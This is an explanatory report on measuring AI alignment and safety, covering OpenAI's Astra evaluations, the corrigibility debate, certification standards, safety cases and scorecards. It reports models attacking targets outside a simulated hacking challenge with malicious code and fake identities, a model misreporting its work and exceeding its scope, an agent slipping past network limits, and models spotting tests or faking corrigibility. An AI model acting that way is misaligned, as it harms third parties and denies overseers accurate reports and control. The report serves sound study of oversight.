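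Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or it may have learned that opportunities to exceed them are usually traps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that the results fit a model that pursues a high score as strongly as before but predicts that more kinds of cheating will be caught. Training against detected misbehaviour can produce this result without changing the underlying motive. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques developed long before the July incident, and that Astra also improved on other kinds of tests, though it still sometimes failed them.

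Isaac King objected that critics would have treated any number as bad news. The objection is fair, because a claim of alignment is useful only if test results could count for it as well as against it. A better test would give the model good reason to believe it won't be caught, while secretly allowing the testers to catch it. Reading a model's written reasoning was once the obvious way to learn its motive, but it has become less reliable.

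The UK AI Security Institute tried something closer to this by giving Astra a difficult simulated hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to win the trust of their developers. When the rules more explicitly prohibited internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

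The model that never touched a decoy still went far beyond its assignment in another setting. But Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence about real use. The institute was still investigating whether that was the case. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of real environments simulated before going out of scope, so a model's belief that nothing is real is a weak safeguard.

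### Whether any level of alignment is enough

Even a perfect test of alignment would need a pass mark. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think one exists. A corrigible system, in his sense, helps people notice and fix their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. Christiano argued that a system can do this without knowing exactly what people want, because even a rough understanding of their wishes includes their wish to be understood more accurately. A sufficiently corrigible system would therefore help correct its remaining faults, and its successors would be more corrigible still.

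An invented example shows how this creates a threshold. Suppose a number measures how far a system falls short of ideal corrigibility, and each round of correction squares that number and divides the result by 0.1.

| Starting fault | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.430 |

The faults shrink if a system starts below 0.1 and grow if it starts above that, so a developer wouldn't need a perfect system. But if the best available test is accurate only to within 0.03, it can't reliably distinguish a system just below 0.1 from one just above it.

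Christiano's argument depends on several premises. The system's faults must leave it mostly willing to accept correction, and it must report them honestly, including those that people would never find alone. People must then use the reports well, and each correction must solve more problems than it creates. Critics doubt the first premise most, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that nobody switches off or changes. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist correction, unless training has removed that reason. A system could also learn to look corrigible, and people would then feel they were making progress as they corrected the faults it chose to show them.

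Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known opposing argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill everyone. Developers could not learn from that failure as they can from the failures of weaker systems, so their methods must work the first time a system is capable enough to cause it. He also expects methods that worked on weaker systems to fail at that point, because a much more capable system has options its predecessors lacked, including successfully deceiving its developers.

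Suppose a company has released 1,000 systems that were too weak to take over a data centre, and none has tried. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the chance that the next release will try, provided that it resembles the others. If the next release is the first that could succeed, the company has no trials of a system with that ability.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a system powerful enough to prevent the danger from other AI if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is far more lenient than any safety regulator would be. He objects that passing earlier tests gives little reason to believe a system has met even that threshold.

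Replying in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that nobody gets a second try after a catastrophe that kills everyone, but denied that this stops people from learning about its causes beforehand. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems, and even train a model to deceive so that they can practise catching it. He also expected AI to improve gradually enough for serious failures to appear before fatal ones. This is a good reply if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones, but practice on weaker systems will help much less if the large failures are caused by an opportunity that only the stronger system has.

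To gather some evidence, researchers could plant several faults in a model, tell it about one, and see whether it helps them find the rest. The results would support Christiano's view if the corrected model had fewer faults of every kind, including kinds nobody had mentioned, and Yudkowsky's if it had only become better at hiding them. Researchers could also test how well alignment results for one generation of models predict the behaviour of the next. OpenAI concedes that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. These experiments would not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns a level of ability that no experiment has safely reached, but they could change how much confidence either side deserves.

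A smaller version of the dispute took place in public after OpenAI called Astra the most aligned model in the world. A user called keltan asked how the company was measuring alignment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon conceded that the metrics don't amount to solving alignment and will at some point break abruptly. When keltan added that low rates of cheating aren't the same as alignment, roon agreed but still said Astra was in some real sense more aligned than Sol.

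Both were probably right. Astra did better than Sol in many tests, which probably reflects some real improvement. "Most aligned in the world" is a much larger claim, because it requires comparing Astra with other companies' models on the same tests, and OpenAI's published alignment tests compared it only with OpenAI's own models. Gavin Leech, another researcher, suggested that companies say "benchmark-aligned" when they mean only that a model did well on alignment benchmarks. That would be more accurate, though companies seem unlikely to use the term in their marketing.

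### Bars inside OpenAI

Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that some of OpenAI's tests at this stage look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay past Codex work to see how the model tends to behave.

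OpenAI published Astra's results but not the level that would have blocked the model. If failing the test of respecting warnings could block the model, OpenAI must have been willing to accept a failure rate of at least 19%. It might have accepted 30%, or had no fixed number and relied on its reviewers' judgement. Outsiders can check that Astra improved on Sol, at least on OpenAI's figures, but they can't tell how close it came to being blocked.

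In November 2026, OpenAI described its safety reviews before internal use and before release, which have the same gap. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. One of its tools stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, an agent got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work.

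"Output stops within 35 seconds" is a threshold criterion that anyone with access and a stopwatch could check. But once staff use a model outside the sandbox, the company relies less on containment, the easiest protection to test, and more on alignment, which has no published pass mark. This reliance on alignment grows as more people use the model.

An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that even if a company follows such a process perfectly, outsiders will learn nothing unless it has published the standard. It asks companies to publish their criteria before deciding, though early publication would not fix a bad standard.

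### A pass mark for recognising tests

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidance on safety cases for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI asks developers in the guidance to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific blocking thresholds. The guidance applies only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company.

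This is sensible in principle, because a developer that can't trust its alignment tests shouldn't treat a good score as permission to continue. But the choice of test matters as much as the limit. With a limit of 10%, Astra would narrowly pass in the simulated Codex work (9.6%) and fail badly in Apollo's tests (41.1%). An outsider would therefore need to know the limit, the tests, and how the developer counts recognition.

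Developers also have to be careful about how they get a model under the limit. Making tests more realistic addresses the problem directly. Training the model to stop mentioning tests would also improve the score, but the model might still recognise them just as often. This second method would be worse than having no limit, because the developer would no longer see signs of recognition and would have a reason to trust the results.

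One way to catch this is to compare the model's behaviour as well as its words. A developer could build test versions of tasks that people really gave the model and check whether the failure rates in tests and in real use match. The limit might be a difference of two percentage points, which all six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study would have exceeded. This method can't cover the most dangerous failures, because they are too rare in real use to provide a rate for comparison.

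### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its work and on staying within its authorised scope. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Maxwell Zeff that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

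If Saachi Jain's "bar" was the previous model's results, it was a pass mark, though a relative one. Its weakness was that a model could pass without improving on the last one. If Astra misled users in 2% of some set of tasks, every later model could do the same and still pass.

A strict rule against getting worse would also be hard to apply. A new model that was exactly as good as the old one would have about a 50% chance of scoring lower on any one test through random variation. With ten independent tests, it would score lower on at least one 99.9% of the time. A workable rule therefore needs a margin, and somebody has to choose its size. OpenAI released Astra despite the drop in monitorability, so it evidently doesn't apply the rule to everything.

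The decision is some evidence for both sides of the theoretical dispute. Testing revealed a problem before release and the company acted on it, which is how Christiano expects developers to learn. But within about a month, the next model in the series was less aligned than the last, so success with one model did not guarantee success with the next. OpenAI hopes to train further versions from the same base model. If one of them passes, outsiders will want to know how many versions failed first and whether the company used the failed tests to guide training.

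Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. That is plausible, but it limits what the episode can prove. Customers dislike an agent that lies about its work, so the company had a commercial reason to hold this one back. A model that was pleasant to use and misbehaved only when nobody could notice would be a harder test of the bar, and the company might not know it had such a model.

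### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic's earlier risk reports described the risk from misaligned models as "very low", but by August 2026 the company described it as "low". If Anthropic had reported only whether each model passed, and "low" counted as a pass, readers would have missed the increase in risk.

But readers can't tell how large the change was, because they don't know what probability either word stands for. Other bodies do define such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 10% or less, though that range would be far too wide for a catastrophe. It would include both a one in ten chance per year, which is 500 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and a one in a million chance, which is well below that limit.

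Anthropic may have good reason to avoid numbers, since nobody can estimate this risk precisely and "0.3%" would look more exact than it was. A range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100" would convey the uncertainty better and still be specific enough to dispute. Either way, the rating remains an improvement criterion until the company says which rating would stop a release.

Outsiders can check the argument behind such a rating more easily than the rating itself. If Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely because monitors would catch it, they can test the monitors. The test might show that the argument is weaker than Anthropic thought, but it wouldn't establish whether the rating should be "low" or something worse.

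### What outside assessors can see

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its work from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

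Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

These are much better targets than "the model is aligned", because each could be shown to be false. A single confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third. Finding no attempt would be weaker evidence, because its strength would depend on how much of the record Apollo saw and whether the monitors had missed anything. The second claim also needs to specify an attack budget, since "strong" tests could mean a week's work or a year's.

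The assessors have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said evaluators would have access like that of employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

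Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, so the public may learn that evidence is missing without learning what it is.

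## Standards and certificates: what exactly is certified

Few people will read Apollo's reports on OpenAI in full. Buyers, investors and insurers usually want a short, independent assessment, and a growing industry sells them one. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. Whether that extra trust is justified depends on what the organisation examined.

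Conformity assessment establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. If a hospital wants a chatbot to book appointments, the seller could show the hospital any of four different kinds of certificate.

| What the certificate covers | What the assessor found | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A measured result | The chatbot booked the right appointment in 97% of 2,000 test calls | Other tasks, later versions, and whether 97% is enough |
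| A process | The seller retests the chatbot after every update and acts on the results | Whether the tests are any good |
| A management system | The seller has policies, gives people responsibility for risks and corrects its mistakes | How well this chatbot works |
| An argument | The evidence supports the claim that the chatbot is acceptably safe for booking appointments | Dangers that neither the seller nor the assessor thought of |

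If a patient mentions chest pain while booking, the 97% is relevant only if some of the test callers did too. The management certificate shows that someone at the company is responsible for risks in general. Only the argument has to cover this danger specifically, provided someone thought of it.

### A management system that has to keep improving

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which it develops or uses AI. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

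Under clause 10.1, the organisation must also "continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the system. An auditor still has to decide whether the organisation conforms, even though the clause appears to set a pure improvement criterion.

Auditors look for evidence of improvement. Suppose a company's internal audit finds that two of its twelve product teams released AI systems without assessing their effects on people. The standard requires the company to correct this, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. If an outside auditor finds a year later that the company changed its release procedure and every team now follows it, the company passes on this point. If nobody has done anything, the auditor records a nonconformity. For a minor one, the company has to produce a plan to fix it. For a major one, such as a routine that has broken down altogether,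 the company can lose its certificate. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

The standard therefore sets a pass threshold for an open-ended aim, but a low one, because it doesn't specify how much improvement is enough. It also requires improvement in the management system, not in the AI itself, so a company whose chatbot made more mistakes every year could in principle keep its certificate if it noticed, recorded and responded to the decline.

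Critics object that this certifies paperwork. The organisation sets its own objectives, so a company that aims for 80% accuracy and achieves it has a better record of meeting its objectives than a rival that aims for 99% and reaches 98%. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and thirteen months later it replaced the scaling policy that had committed it to stop if it lacked the required safeguards. The standard doesn't forbid such a change, because it doesn't prescribe what an organisation must promise.

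Defenders reply that auditors also interview staff and check records against what people do, and that accidents often start with the organisation. Aviation gives them some support. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong, sometimes because of wider failures in the organisation. Before the fatal 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Testing the system against its requirements would not have revealed this, but a well-run hazard review might have.

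This is a good argument for having a management system, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate, since Boeing had plenty of procedures. A buyer can use the certificate to rule out companies where nobody is in charge of AI risks, but needs other evidence about the product. It also helps to check whether a company claims to conform at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, which seems too vague a claim to fail an audit.

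### BSI's three schemes

BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells assessments. It already certified companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and on 14 October 2026 it announced three more schemes, each covering something different.

BSI's performance assessment for large language models tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or summarising tool, with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails in place. It can measure how often answers are correct, whether they agree with the source material and how toxic they are.

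Testing the application is better than testing only the model, because the same model may be harmless when it summarises meeting minutes and dangerous when it summarises drug doses. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never certifies software separately, because a hazard exists only in a particular setting. The customer receives an evaluation that lists results, strengths and areas for improvement, and has to decide whether the results are good enough.

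The risk management assessment covers the process a developer uses to identify and control the risks of one particular product. BSI checks how well the developer does this, and a developer who passes gets a certificate and may display BSI's Mark of Trust. BSI bases the assessment on two guidance documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Neither sets a tolerable level of risk, so the certificate shows that the developer handled the risks competently, but a buyer who sees the mark on a product could easily think it also shows that the remaining risk is tolerable.

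The biometric scheme follows the EU AI Act's formal procedure for systems such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition. The assessor reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. Only a notified body, designated by a national authority, can issue the certificate the Act requires. BSI is still working towards that status, so for now the scheme is a pilot that helps companies prepare. Biometric Update warns that readiness checks, technical tests and voluntary certificates do not replace the assessment the Act requires.

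Notified bodies also need definite criteria to assess against. The Act uses words such as "appropriate", which harmonised European standards are supposed to turn into checkable requirements. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been slow to finish the standards. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation only in October 2025. That month they also agreed to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission would then have to assess and publish them. The delay of the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives everyone more time.

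ISO/IEC 42001 can't simply fill the gap, because it concerns how an organisation manages AI to meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

### One cycle under ETSI TS 104 008

A certificate for a measured result goes out of date when the system changes. The European standards body ETSI tries to solve this with TS 104 008, a specification for continuous assessment described in Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. The provider first turns each applicable requirement into a measure and a threshold. The assessment then runs in repeated cycles.

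Take the hiring tool from the discussion of the AI Act, and suppose its provider has decided that it may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. One cycle could go like this:

1. The provider retrains the tool, which triggers an assessment. A date in the calendar, a change in the incoming data or an odd result could also trigger one.
2. Software gathers the evidence. It runs the new version on the files of 5,000 applicants whom recruiters have judged to be qualified.
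3. The new version rejects 130 of them, or 2.6%. The software compares this with the limit of 2% and marks the requirement as unmet.
4. A report links this status to the evidence and to a named person who is responsible for the risk.
5. That person has engineers correct the tool, and this starts another cycle. The tool now rejects 80 of the 5,000, or 1.6%, and meets the requirement again. The record keeps both results.

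Somebody still has to decide whether the tool may go on ranking applicants between the two cycles.

The pass mark is fixed, but each pass lasts only until the next measurement. Frequent measurement also gives chance more opportunities to produce a wrong result. If the provider checks 1,000 files every week, a tool with a true error rate of 1.8% would exceed the limit by chance in about a quarter of the weeks, and a tool with a rate of 2.2% would meet it in more than a third. If staff get used to false alarms, they will probably start ignoring real ones. The provider needs larger samples or a rule, chosen in advance, for combining several weeks of results.

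The specification also leaves the threshold to the provider, which translates the requirement into a number and, in the self-assessment version, records whether it has passed. In the third-party version, an outside auditor can get direct access to the evidence. That makes it harder to hide a rate of 2.6%, but it doesn't help much if the provider set the limit at 20%.

Automated cycles suit properties that software can measure easily. Software can read a system's shutdown time from a log, but people have to judge whether an applicant was qualified. They have to keep supplying new judgements, or the test will gradually stop representing the applicants who use the tool.

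### The EU code of practice: tiers that have to stay ahead

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, applies the same mixture to the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale.

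Each developer has to write its own framework. It must define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for four specified dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It may add other measures, such as how inclined the model is to misbehave. The developer also explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and it may go ahead with the model only if the risks are acceptable.

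Each danger must have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This requirement stops a developer from running out of thresholds. A company that used OpenAI's High and Critical levels as its only tiers for cyberattacks would have needed a third as soon as Astra reached Critical.

The code also limits developers' freedom by naming dangers their frameworks must cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework, but a signatory can't leave harmful manipulation out of the framework it writes under the code.

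Developers then have to keep both the framework and their reports on individual models up to date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. It assesses the framework at least once a year.

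It is easy to check whether a developer has a measurable risk tier for cyberattacks and whether a report was on time. Whether the developer set a sensible limit for acceptable risk is a matter of judgement, as it is under Article 9, and the Commission's AI Office can dispute the developer's choice.

### Safety cases: passing an argument

If nobody can supply a single number for a system's safety, an assessor can judge a safety case, which is the whole argument that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Anthropic describes the ideal conclusion as a limit on the probability of catastrophe, which is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, and expects a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

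*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of such a limit for the period a system is in use, with lower limits for worse disasters. It sorts the supporting arguments into four types. Suppose a developer wants a model to write code inside the company's network, and wants to rule out the model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

An inability argument is an argument that the model couldn't copy its weights even if it tried and nothing restricted it. A red team lists ways of copying the weights and designs tasks the model would have to master first. The evidence is that the model still fails these tasks after engineers train it specifically to do them. The argument no longer holds if someone later finds a better way to use the model, such as connecting it to new software.

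A control argument is that an unrestricted model could copy the weights, but monitors and network limits would stop it. The testers assume the worst about the model's intentions, so they don't count its good behaviour in tests as evidence.

A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the model could get past the controls but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. This is hard to show when models can recognise tests. Clymer and colleagues thought that showing a model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would probably require fundamental research advances.

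In a deference argument, AI advisers judge the model to be safe, and the developer argues that these advisers are at least as reliable as human experts. Somebody first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy, so this argument has the same difficulties as the previous one.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models became more capable. Astra's classification as Critical already rules out a simple inability argument for cyberattacks. OpenAI relies more on alignment as more people use a model, so its confidence depends more on trustworthiness as mistakes become harder to contain.

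A safety case has a pass mark if the developer states a limit, such as 0.1%. But an assessor may be wrong to accept the argument that the system meets that limit, so Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe the system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment.

The second can matter more. Suppose an assessor accepts an argument that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, a tenth of the limit. But there is a 5% chance that the argument has a hole in it, in which case the true danger is 10%. The overall chance is

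0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%,

or about five times the limit. To get under 0.1%, the assessor would have to be just over 99% sure of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think that red-teaming and random testing, the methods AI developers mostly use, give very low confidence. Producing more of the same evidence won't necessarily help, since critical systems need different methods of engineering from everyday ones.

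### Who looks for the holes?

The company seeking certification usually writes the safety case, so it has an incentive to conclude that its system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the serious fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

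Clymer and colleagues suggest, drawing on Haddon-Cave, that an outside team write a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators hear both sides as in a trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history doesn't show that hearing both sides would work badly for AI.

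Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record doubts inside the case. Anyone can attach a "defeater" to any step, for example "the monitor reads only English". The developer must then refute the doubt or openly accept it as a residual risk, which leaves a useful record for the next reviewer. But somebody has to think of each doubt first, and an outside team with a budget and a reputation to earn will probably think of more than the developer's own staff.

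Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI developers for writing safety cases too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it with bird strikes before release is only one step in the safety argument. AI developers tend to build a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training, with decisions such as which biological texts to leave out of the data, and to continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise they fear "paper safety", in which the company uses the document only to approve what it had already decided to do.

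The paper's argument is weaker for the worst risks. It notes that if human extinction is infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. It suggests that ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") resolves this, because a developer may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But ALARP doesn't resolve the problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

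ALARP needs a finite figure for the harm, and even a conservative one justifies very large sums. A one in a million chance per year of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2003 value per death prevented, avoiding them is worth about £10.7 billion a year, and a disproportion factor of ten raises this to £107 billion. The rule would still give developers a stopping point, but it would be far beyond what any of them spends on safety.

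### UL 4600: a pass that includes ways to be wrong

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn parts of safety cases into hard standards wherever they can. They cite an aviation standard that requires a navigation system to locate the aircraft within a circle with a radius of ten nautical miles, at a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues answer that hard standards are rigid, whereas a safety case should change as people learn.

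Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which an independent assessor then checks. The standard lists many topics the case must cover, including ones that developers might forget, but it sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe a road test.

The developer also has to attach safety performance indicators to the case. Each is a measure with a threshold, and crossing it shows that a claim in the argument is false. For instance, a company might claim that its cars pass closer than 1.5 metres to a cyclist at most once in 10,000 encounters. If its fleet does so 30 times in 100,000, the claim is false and the company has to change the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

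A company can pass UL 4600 by making a thorough argument that its cars are safe and saying in advance what would refute parts of it. It doesn't have to show that the cars meet any universal level of safety. A developer could do the same for a language model. For example, it could claim that its monitor catches 95% of attempts to bypass the sandbox. A red team could test this every week, and if the monitor caught only 80%, the developer would have to re-examine its safety case.

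OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include a few rules of this kind. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

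The vetoes are a real safeguard, but the reviewers all work for the company and read the same document, so four approvals give much less assurance than four independent ones would. The guidelines start before the finished model exists, as Feakins and colleagues think a case should, but they stop too early because they don't cover deployment.

In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but in November it wrote that it had introduced them. Both statements can be true if the new documents fall short of the ideal, so a buyer would learn very little from a certificate with only the words "has a safety case".

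### Grading the assurance separately from the finding

Suppose two auditors each conclude that a company's model weights are safe from criminal gangs. One spent a week reading the company's policies, while the other spent six months interviewing staff, inspecting the equipment and hiring people to try to break in. The reader should trust the second auditor's conclusion much more.

Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes something similar for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems. At the highest, auditors continuously verify the company's claims with methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them.

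The assurance level describes how much work the auditor did to support a conclusion, so a company can get a bad result with high assurance or a good result with almost none. A regulator would need to set a minimum for both the result and the assurance level. If it required only a good result, companies would have a reason to buy the shallowest audit available, because auditors find fewer problems when they examine less.

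The same separation would help readers judge Apollo's findings at OpenAI, because Apollo's access is limited. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* accepts much of this for model evaluations. It says evaluation reports increasingly need to disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. A grade would condense these details into a form that a busy buyer might read.

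### What could an auditor fail a company for?

In late September 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company makes four commitments. It will have "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and it will empower an internal team to make sure the controls work. An external auditor will evaluate how the company has carried out these first two commitments. An independent committee of the board will oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

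An auditor could fail a company for having no team, no controls or no committee. It could probably also fail a company whose team had no access to the models, because that team would clearly not be empowered. It is harder to judge whether controls are robust. Suppose a company's monitors catch 60% of the dangerous actions in a test. One auditor may consider this robust for a new technology, while another fails the company because 40% get through. The Cato Institute asks which agency or document would settle the matter, and finds no answer in the accord.

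The company also chooses its own auditor, and no government licence is required. The Cato Institute likes this flexibility because it avoids the usual problems of licensing and lets the controls change with the technology. But because the standard is vague, a company is unlikely to fail the audit, since it could hire an auditor who considers 60% robust.

The accord may still have some force because, as the Cato Institute notes, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break public promises. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones. Promising "We will have robust controls" carries much less legal risk than promising "our monitors will catch 95% of attempts to bypass the sandbox".

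Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also contains auditing duties. Unlike a voluntary accord, a statute can carry penalties, but the auditor still needs a requirement to check the company against. If that requirement is the company's own safety plan, the auditor can fail the company for breaking the plan but not for writing a weak one.

Others are trying to supply better requirements. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. On 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute set out a programme to work out technical best practice with developers. The institute hopes this work could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate anything.

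The most ambitious plan would create a body that could keep a model off the market. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body funded by the AI companies, with a majority of independent experts on its board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of the year. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

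On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the body's intended name and described it as still being planned. The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

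InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for common safety standards on 30 November without specifying how the limits would be enforced or what part governments might play. Hassabis had named the dangers that his proposed body should test for, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Whoever sets up that body will also have to decide which results would fail a model, and will find very little good practice to copy for deception.

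## Scorecards: how raters combine pass marks and degrees

The planned American standards body can't fail anyone yet, so people mostly use public scorecards to compare AI systems or the companies that make them. A scorecard condenses many results into a few grades or percentages. A good grade may mean that a system is safe enough, or only that it is safer than most, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the raters set the scale.

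### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, a non-profit with academics and technology companies on its board, publishes a safety benchmark for chatbots, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Testers send a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and a group of specialised language models flags the answers that break the benchmark's rules. The official test uses 12,000 secret prompts, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones. The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules.

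| Grade | Share of answers that are violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
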